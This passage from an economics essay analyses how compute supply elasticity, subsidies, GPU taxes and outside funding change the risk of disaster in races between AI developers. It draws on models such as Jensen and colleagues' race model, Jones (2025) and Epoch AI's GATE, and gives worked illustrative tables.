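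A smaller subsidy can raise the risk of disaster. In the same illustration with θ = 1.5, giving just one of the two developers a two-thirds discount raises the risk slightly, from 19.0 to 19.3 percent, mostly because the rival cuts corners to stay in the race. The risk falls to 18.5 percent when the favoured developer pays 9 percent of the rival's price, and to 15.9 percent when it pays 1.5 percent.

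Claim 2 also relies on a prize of fixed size. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would keep spending on it after its rivals had fallen behind, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would then not be strictly true. Their model also does not allow a developer to leave the race, though a rival facing such a subsidy might do so.

It is harder to decide who should receive a moderate subsidy. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one with twice the other's *B*, and let the subsidised one pay half price. If every developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to subsidise the less productive developer, since a wider gap would push the laggard to neglect safety. At higher values of θ, it is better to subsidise the leader, who is then under less pressure to compete. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

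Subsidising the more cautious developer is better only in some cases. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If the disagreement is wide enough, it is better to subsidise the one who expects safety to be hard, but if it is moderate, subsidising the other can be better. When developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, subsidising the one with less to lose is often safer. That developer is more likely to sacrifice safety under pressure, which cheaper compute relieves, while a more careful developer that falls behind sacrifices less safety to catch up.

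Some governments already subsidise compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a programme in Shenzhen worth 500 million yuan a year that covers up to half of firms' compute costs. Jensen and colleagues' comparisons use the same rate, but a programme open to many firms is closer to a general price cut, so Claim 1 is the better guide to its effects.

In the summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* on the quevivasbien site, Jensen is unenthusiastic about using price changes to improve safety. Jensen suggests that conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better.

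### Numerical claims about a single input

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with a formula, so they computed its equilibria numerically. Their program starts with a guess at every developer's purchases, then repeatedly finds each developer's best reply to the others until the choices stop changing. This process isn't guaranteed to converge, though they report that it usually does. They tested each claim at a finite number of parameter values and accepted it if it held at all of them. They therefore describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior", not as mathematical results. The algebra above confirms the threshold in Claim 1 for one version of the model, but only the numerical tests support the results on subsidies.

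They also chose to study compute and leave out labour because one input keeps the model simple and compute has been central to progress in deep learning. They add that capital accumulates more easily than labour after a price change, so developers can respond more readily to cheaper chips than to a change in researchers' wages. This difference limits how far the results extend. If safety work needs experienced people as well as chips, a developer that doubles its safety compute may not get the increase in safety that α implies.

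### Spending on safety as a whole society

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what a society should spend instead of what competing developers would choose. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The money comes out of consumption, so capability work does not have to shrink. If *x* is the share of GDP spent each year, the risk is

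δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*kx*).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and *k* measures how effective the money is. In the baseline δ₀ is 1 percent, to be faced once after ten years, and φ is one half. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The formula then becomes

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*x*).

A society that spends 10 percent of its GDP each year for ten years spends one year's GDP in total, which lowers the total risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The benefits diminish as spending rises. The first 5 percent of GDP lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points, the next 5 percent by 0.10 and the next by 0.07.

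Jones finds the level of spending at which the last dollar brings as much benefit through lower risk as it would through consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, so optimal spending in the model is large.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
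|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These results hold without any concern for future generations, but they depend on the ranges Jones chose, and there is little evidence on how effective the spending would be.

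In the model, the price of safety inputs such as researchers and chips does not rise with spending. The formula converts money directly into lower risk, with each further dollar achieving less. Suppose, for illustration, that a rush to spend 15.8 percent of GDP raised the average price of those inputs by half. The money would then buy what 10.5 percent of GDP buys in the baseline, and the remaining risk would be 0.74 percent instead of 0.67 percent. Assuming lower effectiveness from the start would not capture this price increase properly, because it would make the first dollar less useful as well as the last.

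Higher prices would not necessarily justify spending less. As effectiveness falls from 80 to 50 to 20 percent across three of the rows above, the best share rises from 12.5 to 15.8 percent and then drops to 7.2 percent. When spending is very effective, a society can stop early because it has already removed most of the risk that spending can remove.

The sums involved make constant prices hard to believe, at least over a few years. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. A tenth of that would pay for 31,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, whereas Glass.ai counted a few hundred safety staff.

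Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and use the revenue for safety research. Jensen and colleagues' model helps assess the tax, but not the research spending. If developers can buy any number of chips at a given price, they bear the whole tax. In the two-developer illustration, a tax that doubled the price would lower the risk of disaster from 19.0 to 17.9 percent if θ were 1.5, but raise it to 21.0 percent if θ were 0.5. In the second case, the tax-funded research would first have to make up for the safety work that developers dropped. Safety researchers use GPUs too, so they would also pay the tax unless the government exempted them.

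### Buyers large enough to move the price

A buyer can take a price as given only if it is too small to change that price, and the largest developers are not small. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, according to its filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an estimate of up to $807 billion, which is higher because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

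Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest deals would cost Anthropic an average of about $103 billion a year once the equipment is in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts worldwide spending on data centres by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion this year. The first figure is mostly future rent and the second is mostly current construction, so their ratio of about one tenth is only a rough guide to Anthropic's share of the market.

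When a large buyer orders more, it pushes up the price of everything else it buys. The true cost of its last unit is therefore

*P* × (1 + 1/ε(developer)),

where ε(developer) is the supply elasticity that this one buyer faces. A developer with a tenth of a completely fixed supply faced an elasticity of 9 in the earlier example, so its last unit costs it 11 percent more than the market price. For a developer with half the supply, the last unit costs twice the market price. At Anthropic's apparent size, treating the price as given is a modest error, though it becomes a larger one when a model does so for every developer at once.

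Developers also cannot always buy chips at the going price. According to Forlini, Anthropic calls the compute market "intensely competitive" in its filing and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could put their own needs first. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. Once Anthropic has signed such a contract, leaving a chip idle saves no money, so the only cost of using the chip for a safety test is the opportunity cost.

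The objection is weaker for safety compute than for compute as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work takes 4 percent of Anthropic's compute. Doubling that share would have cost about $360 million in the first half of 2026, or roughly $700 million over a year. The annual figure is about 0.1 percent of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on compute clusters in 2026. An order of that size, placed early enough, would hardly change the price of chips, even if the buyer's other orders did.

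Outside testing, by contrast, is a small expense for a developer, but few organisations other than frontier developers and governments have any reason to pay for tests of frontier models. As an illustration, if three developers each bought a third of all evaluators' time, with an overall supply elasticity of 0.5 and η = 1, each would face a supply elasticity of 3.5. Another hour of testing would then cost a developer 29 percent more than the going rate, because hiring for that hour would raise the rate it pays for all its other hours.

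## The case for supply that responds slowly and at rising cost

The supply of compute is close to fixed over a quarter, but over five years developers can pay for new chip factories. A model that gives compute a single supply elasticity will therefore be wrong about at least one of those periods.

A better model describes how the stock of chips grows. It should include an adjustment cost, so that each extra chip costs more the faster the industry expands. It should also include a time to build, a delay that money cannot remove because an unfinished factory makes no chips at any price.

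### How GATE sets compute investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, works out the first of these in detail. It models automation and economic growth and includes neither catastrophic risk nor compute used for safety work, but a safety model could borrow its account of how compute grows.

A single planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, compute hardware, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides compute between training AI models and running them. The aim is to maximise

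∫ *e*^(−(β − *g*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) d*t*,

where *c* is consumption per person, β is a discount rate of 5 percent a year, *g* is population growth and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Spending on compute rises until the last dollar does as much good through later consumption as it would if people consumed it today. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Epoch AI calls this feedback loop the core dynamic of the model.

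The stock of compute, *Q*, changes by

d*Q*/d*t* = *I*(new)*H* − δ*Q*.

*H* is the computing capacity that a dollar of hardware provides, and *I*(new) is the hardware added each year, valued at its base price, the price without any hurry. About 30 percent of the stock (δ) wears out or becomes obsolete each year. To add that hardware, the planner has to spend

*I*(total) = *Q*/(χ*aH*) × [(1 + *aI*(new)*H*/*Q*)^χ − 1].

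Here *a* is a timescale in years and χ is an exponent that sets how steeply costs rise. Yearly additions as a share of the stock are *x* = *I*(new)*H*/*Q*. The average unit then costs [(1 + *ax*)^χ − 1]/(χ*ax*) times the base price, and the last unit costs (1 + *ax*)^(χ−1) times the base price.

Both costs approach the base price as additions shrink toward zero. If *a* is zero, both costs equal the base price at any speed of expansion, which is the assumption that developers can buy any amount at a given price. If *a* is enormous, any expansion is unaffordable, and the stock can only shrink as it wears out. With χ = 2, the function becomes the quadratic cost that *GATE* uses for ordinary capital.

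For compute, the default exponent is 4, with a range from 3 to 5. The reason given is that AI chips depend on a supply chain of advanced machines and materials that is hard to expand, so buyers in a hurry pay unusually large premiums. The default timescale is two years, compared with one year for ordinary capital. This is based on a sample of 635 chip factory projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to get from construction to production, depending on the region. Spending on compute starts at $200 billion a year because major AI firms spent about $50 billion a quarter in 2024.

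The next table applies these defaults. Costs are multiples of the base price.

| Yearly additions, share of stock | Compute: average cost | Compute: cost of last unit | Ordinary capital: average cost | Ordinary capital: cost of last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 27.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

An industry that adds 30 percent to its compute each year only replaces what it loses, yet with these settings it already pays 2.3 times the base price. This probably overstates the cost, because the factories that made the old chips can usually make their replacements.

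In a simpler formula, *I* units of investment cost *kI*⁴ in total, and the last unit costs 4*kI*³. Investment is then proportional to the cube root of the price buyers will pay for that unit, so a 1 percent higher price brings about a third of a percent more investment, an elasticity of one third. The elasticity falls as the exponent rises, from one with a quadratic cost (*kI*², where the last unit costs 2*kI*) to one half with an exponent of 3 and one quarter with an exponent of 5.

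In the full function, the elasticity approaches these figures only when expansion is very fast. Its exact value is (1 + *ax*)/[(χ − 1)*ax*]. With the default compute settings, it is 0.67 when additions are 50 percent of the stock and 0.5 when they are 100 percent.

### From one quarter to five years

That elasticity describes new chips, but a safety model usually needs the response of the total stock. Suppose an industry adds 50 percent to its stock each year and loses 30 percent. If buyers become permanently willing to pay 10 percent more for the last unit, additions rise to 53.2 percent of the stock, a difference that is small at first but accumulates.

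The last column of the table uses the displacement formula from the first section, with the assumption that other users cut back by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price.

| Time since the price rose | Increase in total compute | Supply elasticity over that period | New supply in ten extra units for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8% | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 3.3% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 6.7% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
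| 5 years | 17.5% | 1.75 | 6.4 |

Even the three-month figure is generous. In *GATE* new compute arrives as soon as the planner pays for it, and the high cost of hurrying has to stand in for the wait. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models the wait separately. Orders, ι, enter a backlog, *q*, and a constant fraction μ of the backlog arrives each year:

d*q*/d*t* = ι − μ*q*.

If the average wait is one year (μ = 1), 22 percent of an order arrives within three months and 63 percent within a year, but a real factory delivers nothing until it opens. The same model adds adjustment costs and prices that rise with the amount bought. It also links compute to electricity, so that the stock of chips cannot exceed what the available power can run.

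### What this adds to a safety model

A chip bought today will be useful for several years, so a developer compares its cost with everything it expects the chip to be worth. If λ is the opportunity cost of a unit of compute, as in the first section, and ρ is the developer's discount rate, it keeps ordering until

cost of the last unit = ∫ λ(*t*) *e*^(−(ρ + δ)*t*) d*t*.

This leaves out a smaller benefit, that a larger stock makes later expansion cheaper. Expected profits now affect today's orders. In the illustrative industry, with ρ at 5 percent, orders rise by 52 percent if developers expect the value of compute to double permanently, and by 18 percent if they expect the increase to last only a year.

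A bigger prize for being first therefore raises λ at once, which makes safety work more expensive now, and brings more chips later. If total compute were fixed, only the cost of safety work would rise, and if developers could buy any amount at a constant price, only the amount of compute would rise. A lasting safety requirement adds a use for compute, which also raises λ and leads developers to order more chips.

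#### Revenue and later orders

A safety rule that takes compute away from customers can also reduce the total compute available later, because it lowers the revenue that pays for new chips. Gan's allocation model leaves this link out, but *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* includes it by having developers reinvest a share of their operating profit in compute, power, data and safety.

When the cost of compute rises with the amount bought, a cut in spending reduces purchases less than proportionally. Suppose the illustrative industry loses revenue and spends 10 percent less on new compute. At a constant price it would add 10 percent less, and after two years its stock would be 9.5 percent smaller than otherwise. With the default adjustment costs it adds only 4.9 percent less, and the stock ends up 4.7 percent smaller, because the units it forgoes are the most expensive. If a single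 developer made the same cut, its purchases would fall by more, because its own cutback hardly lowers the market price. But a developer with as much cash as Anthropic need not cut its orders after one poor year, though it might if it expected revenue to stay low.

Fewer chips would slow capability work but also leave less compute for safety work. Whether the risk of disaster falls depends on the safety tax, as it does in Jensen and colleagues' model when compute becomes more expensive.

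#### Sudden and early commitments

Timing matters most for safety commitments that need a lot of compute. If a government required developers to put an extra 10 percent of the industry's compute into safety work from tomorrow, all of it would have to come from other uses. With two years' notice, the industry could build the extra capacity by adding 54.8 percent a year instead of 50, and the last unit would cost 15 percent more. With one year's notice, it would cost 31 percent more. With three months' notice, the formula gives 2.6 times the cost, but no new factory would open in time. Developers would probably both divert compute and build more, adding chips until the last one cost as much as the other work it kept from being displaced was worth.

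Advance notice of a safety rule helps only if developers believe the rule will last. Gan cites a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that the company may be left with poorly suited leased or dedicated infrastructure if its needs change. A developer that expects the government to drop the rule has little reason to take that risk. Dropping the rule after chips ordered for safety work arrive can also leave the industry with more compute for capability work than it would have had without the rule, because those chips can often train the next model instead.

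The stock of compute also shrinks slowly. The planner in *GATE* cannot turn chips back into consumption, so the stock falls only as chips wear out. If all orders stopped, 74 percent of the stock would remain after one year and 55 percent after two. A tax on new chips would therefore do little in its first few months to reduce the compute developers already have.

### Judgements in place of estimates

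Nobody fitted the exponent to data on how chip supply responds to prices, which weakens this case. *GATE* lists the adjustment costs of compute among its highly uncertain inputs. Construction times give some support for the two-year timescale, but they don't show how much more it costs to finish a factory sooner. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls the assumptions about adjustment costs "controversial" and asks for the reasoning behind the formulas.

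Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. According to the parameter tables, an economy with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale that invests 100 percent of its capital stock in a year loses around 70 percent of the investment to adjustment costs, but the formula gives 27 percent. The starting values for compute are odder. The default starting capacity for running AI systems would cost $10 billion at the base price. Spending $200 billion a year would then add hardware worth only $12.8 billion at that price, so the industry would pay almost 16 times the base price. The default is a tenth of a rough estimate of the world's computing capacity, because not all of that capacity can go to AI. Even with the full estimate, the industry would pay 3.9 times the base price.

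The planner's chosen investment is even further from reality. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default run puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Adding uncertainty for investors, and research whose benefits partly go to others, lowers that only to around 15 percent. They describe their conclusions as qualitative and say they are not sure what explains the gap. One possible explanation is that the planner counts benefits that no single company could collect. The planner also ignores the dangers of AI, which Golub says could mean that slower development is better for society. Researchers building a safety model have good reason to borrow the cost function, but not the investment path.

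Uncertainty about the cost function's settings is a weaker objection than it seems, because the simpler assumptions, fixed supply and a constant price, are judgements too. They are the extreme values of the same timescale, and neither is better supported by evidence over a period of several years. Testing the ranges for the exponent and timescale can also show which results hold throughout. In the illustrative industry, the mildest settings (an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year) give a supply elasticity of 0.8 after one year and 4.4 after five. The harshest settings (an exponent of 5 and a timescale of four years) give 0.2 and 0.9. These ranges are too wide to predict how many chips a safety rule would take from other work. But in both cases the five-year response is about five times the one-year response or more, so the advantage of early notice does not depend on the exact settings.

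A hard limit on compute would weaken the argument more than a wrong exponent would. *GATE* acknowledges that shortages of electricity or advanced chip manufacturing could restrict compute in ways that rising costs do not fully capture. For example, a developer waiting for a power connection can run only a fixed amount of compute until the connection is ready, however much it pays for chips.

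## How much safety work each assumption predicts

Jensen and colleagues had to compute their race numerically, but a simplified version is easy to solve by hand under every assumption about supply. The numbers in this version are illustrations, not estimates.

Two identical developers buy compute at a price *r* per unit. Each puts *X* units into safety and *p* units into capability. A unit of capability compute adds one unit of performance. The odds that a developer's system is safe equal *X*, so the probability that it is safe is

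σ = *X*/(1 + *X*).

For now there is no safety tax, so better performance makes safety no harder to achieve. A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its part of the two developers' total performance, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A safe win is worth *V* to the winner. If the winner causes a disaster, both developers lose *D*. Developer 1 then expects

*u*₁ = *q*₁σ₁*V* − (1 − *q*₁σ₁ − *q*₂σ₂)*D* − *r*(*X*₁ + *p*₁).

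Both developers make the same choices, so each wins half the time. Another unit of safety compute matters to a developer only if it wins. In that case it raises the probability of a safe outcome by 1/(1 + *X*)², and a safe outcome is better than a disaster by *V* + *D*. The developer keeps buying until the expected gain equals the price, which gives

(1 + *X*)² = (*V* + *D*)/(2*r*).

Another unit of capability compute raises the developer's chance of winning by 1/(4*p*). It does not change the risk of disaster, because the rival's system is exactly as safe. The developer gains only a better chance at a prize that is worth *V* with probability σ, so it buys until

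*p* = *V*σ/(4*r*).

Suppose *V* = 24, *D* = 26 and *r* = 1. Then (1 + *X*)² is 25, so each developer puts 4 units into safety and 4.8 into capability, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. Each expects to lose 4.4 by racing but would expect to lose 5.2 by staying out, because the rival would then win and might still cause a disaster. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in a similar position when their number exceeds the critical level.

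### Tripling the prize

Now let the prize triple to 72, perhaps because customers will pay far more for the best model. The effect on safety depends on how much extra compute suppliers provide. Let the supply per developer be

8.8 × *r*^ε,

where ε is the supply elasticity. At a price of 1 this is the 8.8 units that each developer used before. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives compute a supply curve of the same form, based on a cost of production that rises with each further unit. The price adjusts until developers want exactly the amount that suppliers offer.

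| Supply elasticity | Price | Safety compute | Capability compute | Spending on safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prize rises | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.0 | 20.0% |
| 0 (fixed supply) | 2.56 | 3.38 | 5.42 | 8.6 | 22.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.17 | 3.75 | 6.53 | 8.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.38 | 1.96 | 4.00 | 7.35 | 7.8 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 4.57 | 9.34 | 7.2 | 18.0% |
| Unlimited supply at a price of 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 15.43 | 6.0 | 14.3% |

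Tripling the prize makes the race more dangerous if the supply of compute is fixed and safer if developers can buy any amount. Developers want more compute for capability because winning is worth three times as much. They also want more for safety because a disaster would destroy the larger prize. But the loss from a disaster, *V* + *D*, rises only 96 percent, from 50 to 98, because *D* has not changed.

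If the price stays at 1, developers can buy more compute for both safety and capability. If supply is fixed, the two uses compete for the same chips, and capability gets a larger share because its value has grown more. Safety compute increases only if the price rises by less than 96 percent. At a supply elasticity of about 0.38, the price rises by that much and safety compute stays at 4 units.

Spending is a poor guide to how much safety work developers do. With fixed supply, each developer spends more than twice as much on safety after the prize rises but does 16 percent less safety work. Its total compute bill after the rise is between 21.4 and 22.5 in every case, although the compute it gets ranges from 8.8 to 21.4 units. Safety's share of compute is also misleading, since it falls from 45 to 38 percent with fixed supply but to 28 percent with unlimited supply, where the risk is lowest.

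When supply responds weakly to price, much of what buyers pay goes to suppliers as profit. With the supply curve in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, production costs make up a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of what buyers pay, where ε is the elasticity of supply. That fraction is one half at an elasticity of 1, but only one sixth at 0.2.

The break-even elasticity of 0.38 applies only to these parameter values and is not an estimate for the real chip market. If *D* is 10 instead of 26, the break-even falls to 0.15, and if *D* is 40, it rises to 0.56. When the loss from a disaster is large compared with the prize, a bigger prize raises the incentive for safety by a smaller proportion, so supply has to be more elastic to break even.

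Some changes reduce the risk under either supply assumption. Suppose the prize stays at 24 and *D* rises from 26 to 40, as it might if disasters damaged developers' other businesses more. The risk falls from 20 to 18.6 percent with fixed supply and to 17.7 percent with unlimited supply. The supply assumption affects how much the risk falls, but it falls in both cases because only the value of safety has gone up.

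### Owned chips and purchased chips

Fixed supply can mean that each developer owns a fixed endowment of compute, or that the two developers buy from an industry total that cannot grow. A developer that owns 8.8 units pays nothing for them, but after the prize triples, the opportunity cost of using each unit is 2.56. This is also the market-clearing price when the industry has 17.6 units for sale, so each developer puts 3.38 units into safety in both cases.

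Dividing one of the two conditions above by the other shows why:

*p* = *X*(1 + *X*) × *V*/[2(*V* + *D*)].

The price no longer appears in this equation, which together with the fixed total determines the split. Only the size of *D* relative to *V* matters. If developers lost nothing beyond the prize in a disaster (*D* = 0), a bigger prize would not change the split. If *D* is positive, a bigger prize raises the risk, but only up to a limit of about 25 percent in this example. With unlimited supply, the risk would instead fall towards zero as the prize grew.

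The two versions differ in who gets the money. In the market, chip suppliers collect about 22.5 from each developer instead of 8.8, while developers that own their chips keep the gain. An economist can therefore use an endowment model to study the split between safety and other work even if developers buy their chips, but not to study their profits or whether they stay in the race.

The equivalence also depends on the developers being identical. If one values compute more than the other, a market lets it buy some of the other's share, whereas fixed endowments leave both shares unchanged. Large buyers may also bid to hurt their rivals. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established firms recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential entrants, and that this works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic. If the two developers in the race first bid for compute and then each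 allocated what it had bought, such tactics would change the price, but identical developers would still get half the compute each. An established developer facing a newcomer could get more than half.

#### A total that grows on its own

Now suppose that the total doubles to 17.6 units per developer, whatever happens to the prize. If the prize stays at 24, the risk falls from 20 to 13.6 percent. If the prize triples, the risk falls only to 15.9 percent. The bigger prize therefore makes the risk 2.3 percentage points higher than it would have been, but comparing risk before and after would not show this harm, because the risk falls in both cases.

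#### A third developer

The effect of adding another developer also depends on what a model keeps fixed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms share a fixed pool, so each gets less when another joins. In Gan's race model, every developer keeps its own compute as others are added. Suppose a third developer joins the illustrative race after the prize has tripled. If the three developers must share 17.6 units, the risk rises from 22.9 to 30.7 percent. If the newcomer brings 8.8 units of its own, the risk rises to only 25.1 percent. With unlimited supply, it rises from 14.3 to 17.5 percent.

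A third developer makes this race more dangerous under every assumption, but the danger rises more than three times as much when all three share one pool of chips as when the newcomer brings its own. A policy that keeps competitors out would therefore look much more valuable in the shared-pool model than in the other.

### The first year and the fifth

If supply responds slowly, the bigger prize raises the risk at first and lowers it later. The next table shows the race after the prize triples, using the supply elasticities of the illustrative industry with *GATE*'s default adjustment costs.

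| Time for supply to respond | Supply elasticity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prize rises | – | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 0.08 | 22.0% |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 20.3% |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 18.8% |
| 5 years | 1.75 | 16.9% |

The risk returns to its old level a little after the first year. This takes less than a year with the lowest adjustment costs in the same ranges, and about two years with the highest. These times are approximate because the elasticities came from a 10 percent price rise, while the price here at first more than doubles.

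The later improvement does not help if the race ends first. Developers that expect to reach the decisive system within a year will divide the chips they can get by then. A model that uses the five-year elasticity would predict that a bigger prize makes such a race safer, but in this example a bigger prize makes the race more dangerous.

### When better performance makes safety harder

The race model has so far assumed no safety tax. With one, the odds that a system is safe become *X*/*p*^θ, so extra compute for capability lowers those odds for a given *X* as well as helping a developer win the race.

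The next table repeats the calculation for four values of θ. Each row shows the risk before the prize triples and the risk afterwards, both when each developer's total stays fixed and when each developer can buy as much as it wants at a price of 1. The starting risks differ because the safety tax affects developers' choices even before the prize rises.

| Safety tax, θ | Risk before | Risk after, fixed supply | Risk after, unlimited supply |
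|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 24.4% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

In this example, even a moderate safety tax of 0.5 removes the benefit of unlimited supply. The bigger prize then raises the risk slightly, though much less than with fixed supply. At θ = 1 the supply assumption makes no difference, because the risk is *V*/(3*V* + 2*D*) regardless of the price or amount of compute.

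The ranking reverses above θ = 1, where the race is safer with fixed supply. This follows from Jensen and colleagues' Claim 1, since the only difference between the last two columns is that compute costs more when supply is fixed. The gap at θ = 1.5 is less than one percentage point, but it shows that responsive supply is not always good for safety. An economist therefore needs to know the safety tax to say which supply assumption is more optimistic.

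### What extra money for safety buys

If a government or charity gives developers, universities or testing organisations more money for safety work, how much extra work they do depends on who else uses the same input, such as compute, and how much more of it suppliers provide.

The standard approach comes from the appraisal of public projects. *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) considers a new project that buys an input, such as cement, and pushes up its price. Producers then make more and other buyers use less. The share of the project's input that comes from each source depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. The displacement formula in the first section, η/(ε + η), applies this rule.

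That formula is accurate when safety work uses only a small part of the input. A more general version needs safety's share, *w*, which leaves a share 1 − *w* for other uses. If the price rises by π percent, suppliers increase the total by επ percent. Other users cut back by ηπ percent, which frees (1 − *w*)ηπ percent of the total. If safety work's use of the input grows by *g* percent, it takes an extra *wg* percent of the total, so

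*wg* = επ + (1 − *w*)ηπ.

The part that comes from other uses is therefore

displacement = (1 − *w*)η / [ε + (1 − *w*)η].

To find out what money buys, suppose that the budget for safety work rises by *m* percent. Some of the increase pays for more of the input and some pays a higher price for all of it, so for small changes *m* = *g* + π. Combining this with the equation above gives

*g*/*m* = [ε + (1 − *w*)η] / [ε + (1 − *w*)η + *w*].

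The left-hand side is the percentage by which safety work's use of the input grows when its funding rises by 1%. It is close to 1 if safety work uses a tiny share of the input, whatever the supply elasticity.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety work uses 5 percent of compute, that the supply of compute is completely fixed and that η = 1. A 10 percent larger safety budget then buys 9.5 percent more compute for safety. All of the extra compute comes from other uses, but the price rises by only half a percent because safety work is such a small share of demand.

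The result could be very different for evaluators. If 80 percent of their time already goes to safety work, the supply elasticity is 0.2 and η is again 1, the same 10 percent increase in money buys only 3.3 percent more evaluation. The rest goes into higher pay, including for evaluators who would have done the work anyway. Half the extra evaluation comes from new supply, so displacement is lower than it is for compute, but the increase in safety work is much smaller.

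The next table adds other supply elasticities. Both the shares and the elasticities are illustrations.

| Input | Safety's share | Supply elasticity | Extra safety input from 10% more money | Part taken from other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5% | 0 | 9.5% | All |
| Compute | 5% | 1 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Evaluators | 80% | 0 | 2.0% | All |
| Evaluators | 80% | 0.2 | 3.3% | 50% |
| Evaluators | 80% | 1 | 6.0% | 17% |

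How much extra safety work a budget buys depends on safety's share of the input as well as on the supply elasticity. Going from fixed supply to an elasticity of 1 hardly changes how much compute the budget can buy, but it triples the extra evaluation. A funder that only wants more compute for safety therefore does not need to know much about compute's supply elasticity. It does need to know the elasticity if it wants to predict what other work will stop.

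The formula treats the whole safety budget as a fixed sum of money. If developers responded to a grant by cutting their own safety budgets, *m* would be smaller than the grant suggests. The formula also assumes that an evaluator is equally useful whoever pays. Outside funding may be worth more than the same amount from a developer if it lets evaluators publish results that the developer would prefer to keep private.

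#### Evidence from public research

Economists have studied the same problem in government spending on science. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, notes that spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average wage, so it can rise without adding any research. In the simplest case, the number of scientists and engineers available to private firms is fixed, and a research subsidy raises their pay in proportion. A firm can use its subsidy to hire more of them only by taking them from other firms. In the funding formula, this is the case where *w* = 1 and ε = 0, so additional money adds no research.

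The evidence suggests that part of the money goes into higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data to show that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of American scientists. Conventional estimates of the spending's effect may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, and that on Goolsbee's estimates this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. If the money for physicists also grew by 11 percent, more than half of the increase went into higher pay. Romer calls the data crude, and the estimates cover only a few years.

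The AI illustrations fall on both sides of Goolsbee's range. Assuming that 10 percent more money buys 10 percent more safety compute would overstate the increase by about 5 percent. For evaluators with a supply elasticity of 0.2, the same assumption would overstate the increase by 200 percent.

Romer prefers paying to train more scientists, for example through grants to universities, to paying firms to compete for existing ones. With the same illustrative numbers for evaluators, training enough people to increase supply by 10 percent at the old rate of pay would increase safety evaluation by 8.3 percent, even if the safety budget stayed the same. The increase is less than 10 percent because pay drops and some evaluators leave. The comparison with 3.3 percent leaves out the cost of training and the years it takes, so it does not prove that training is the better use of money.

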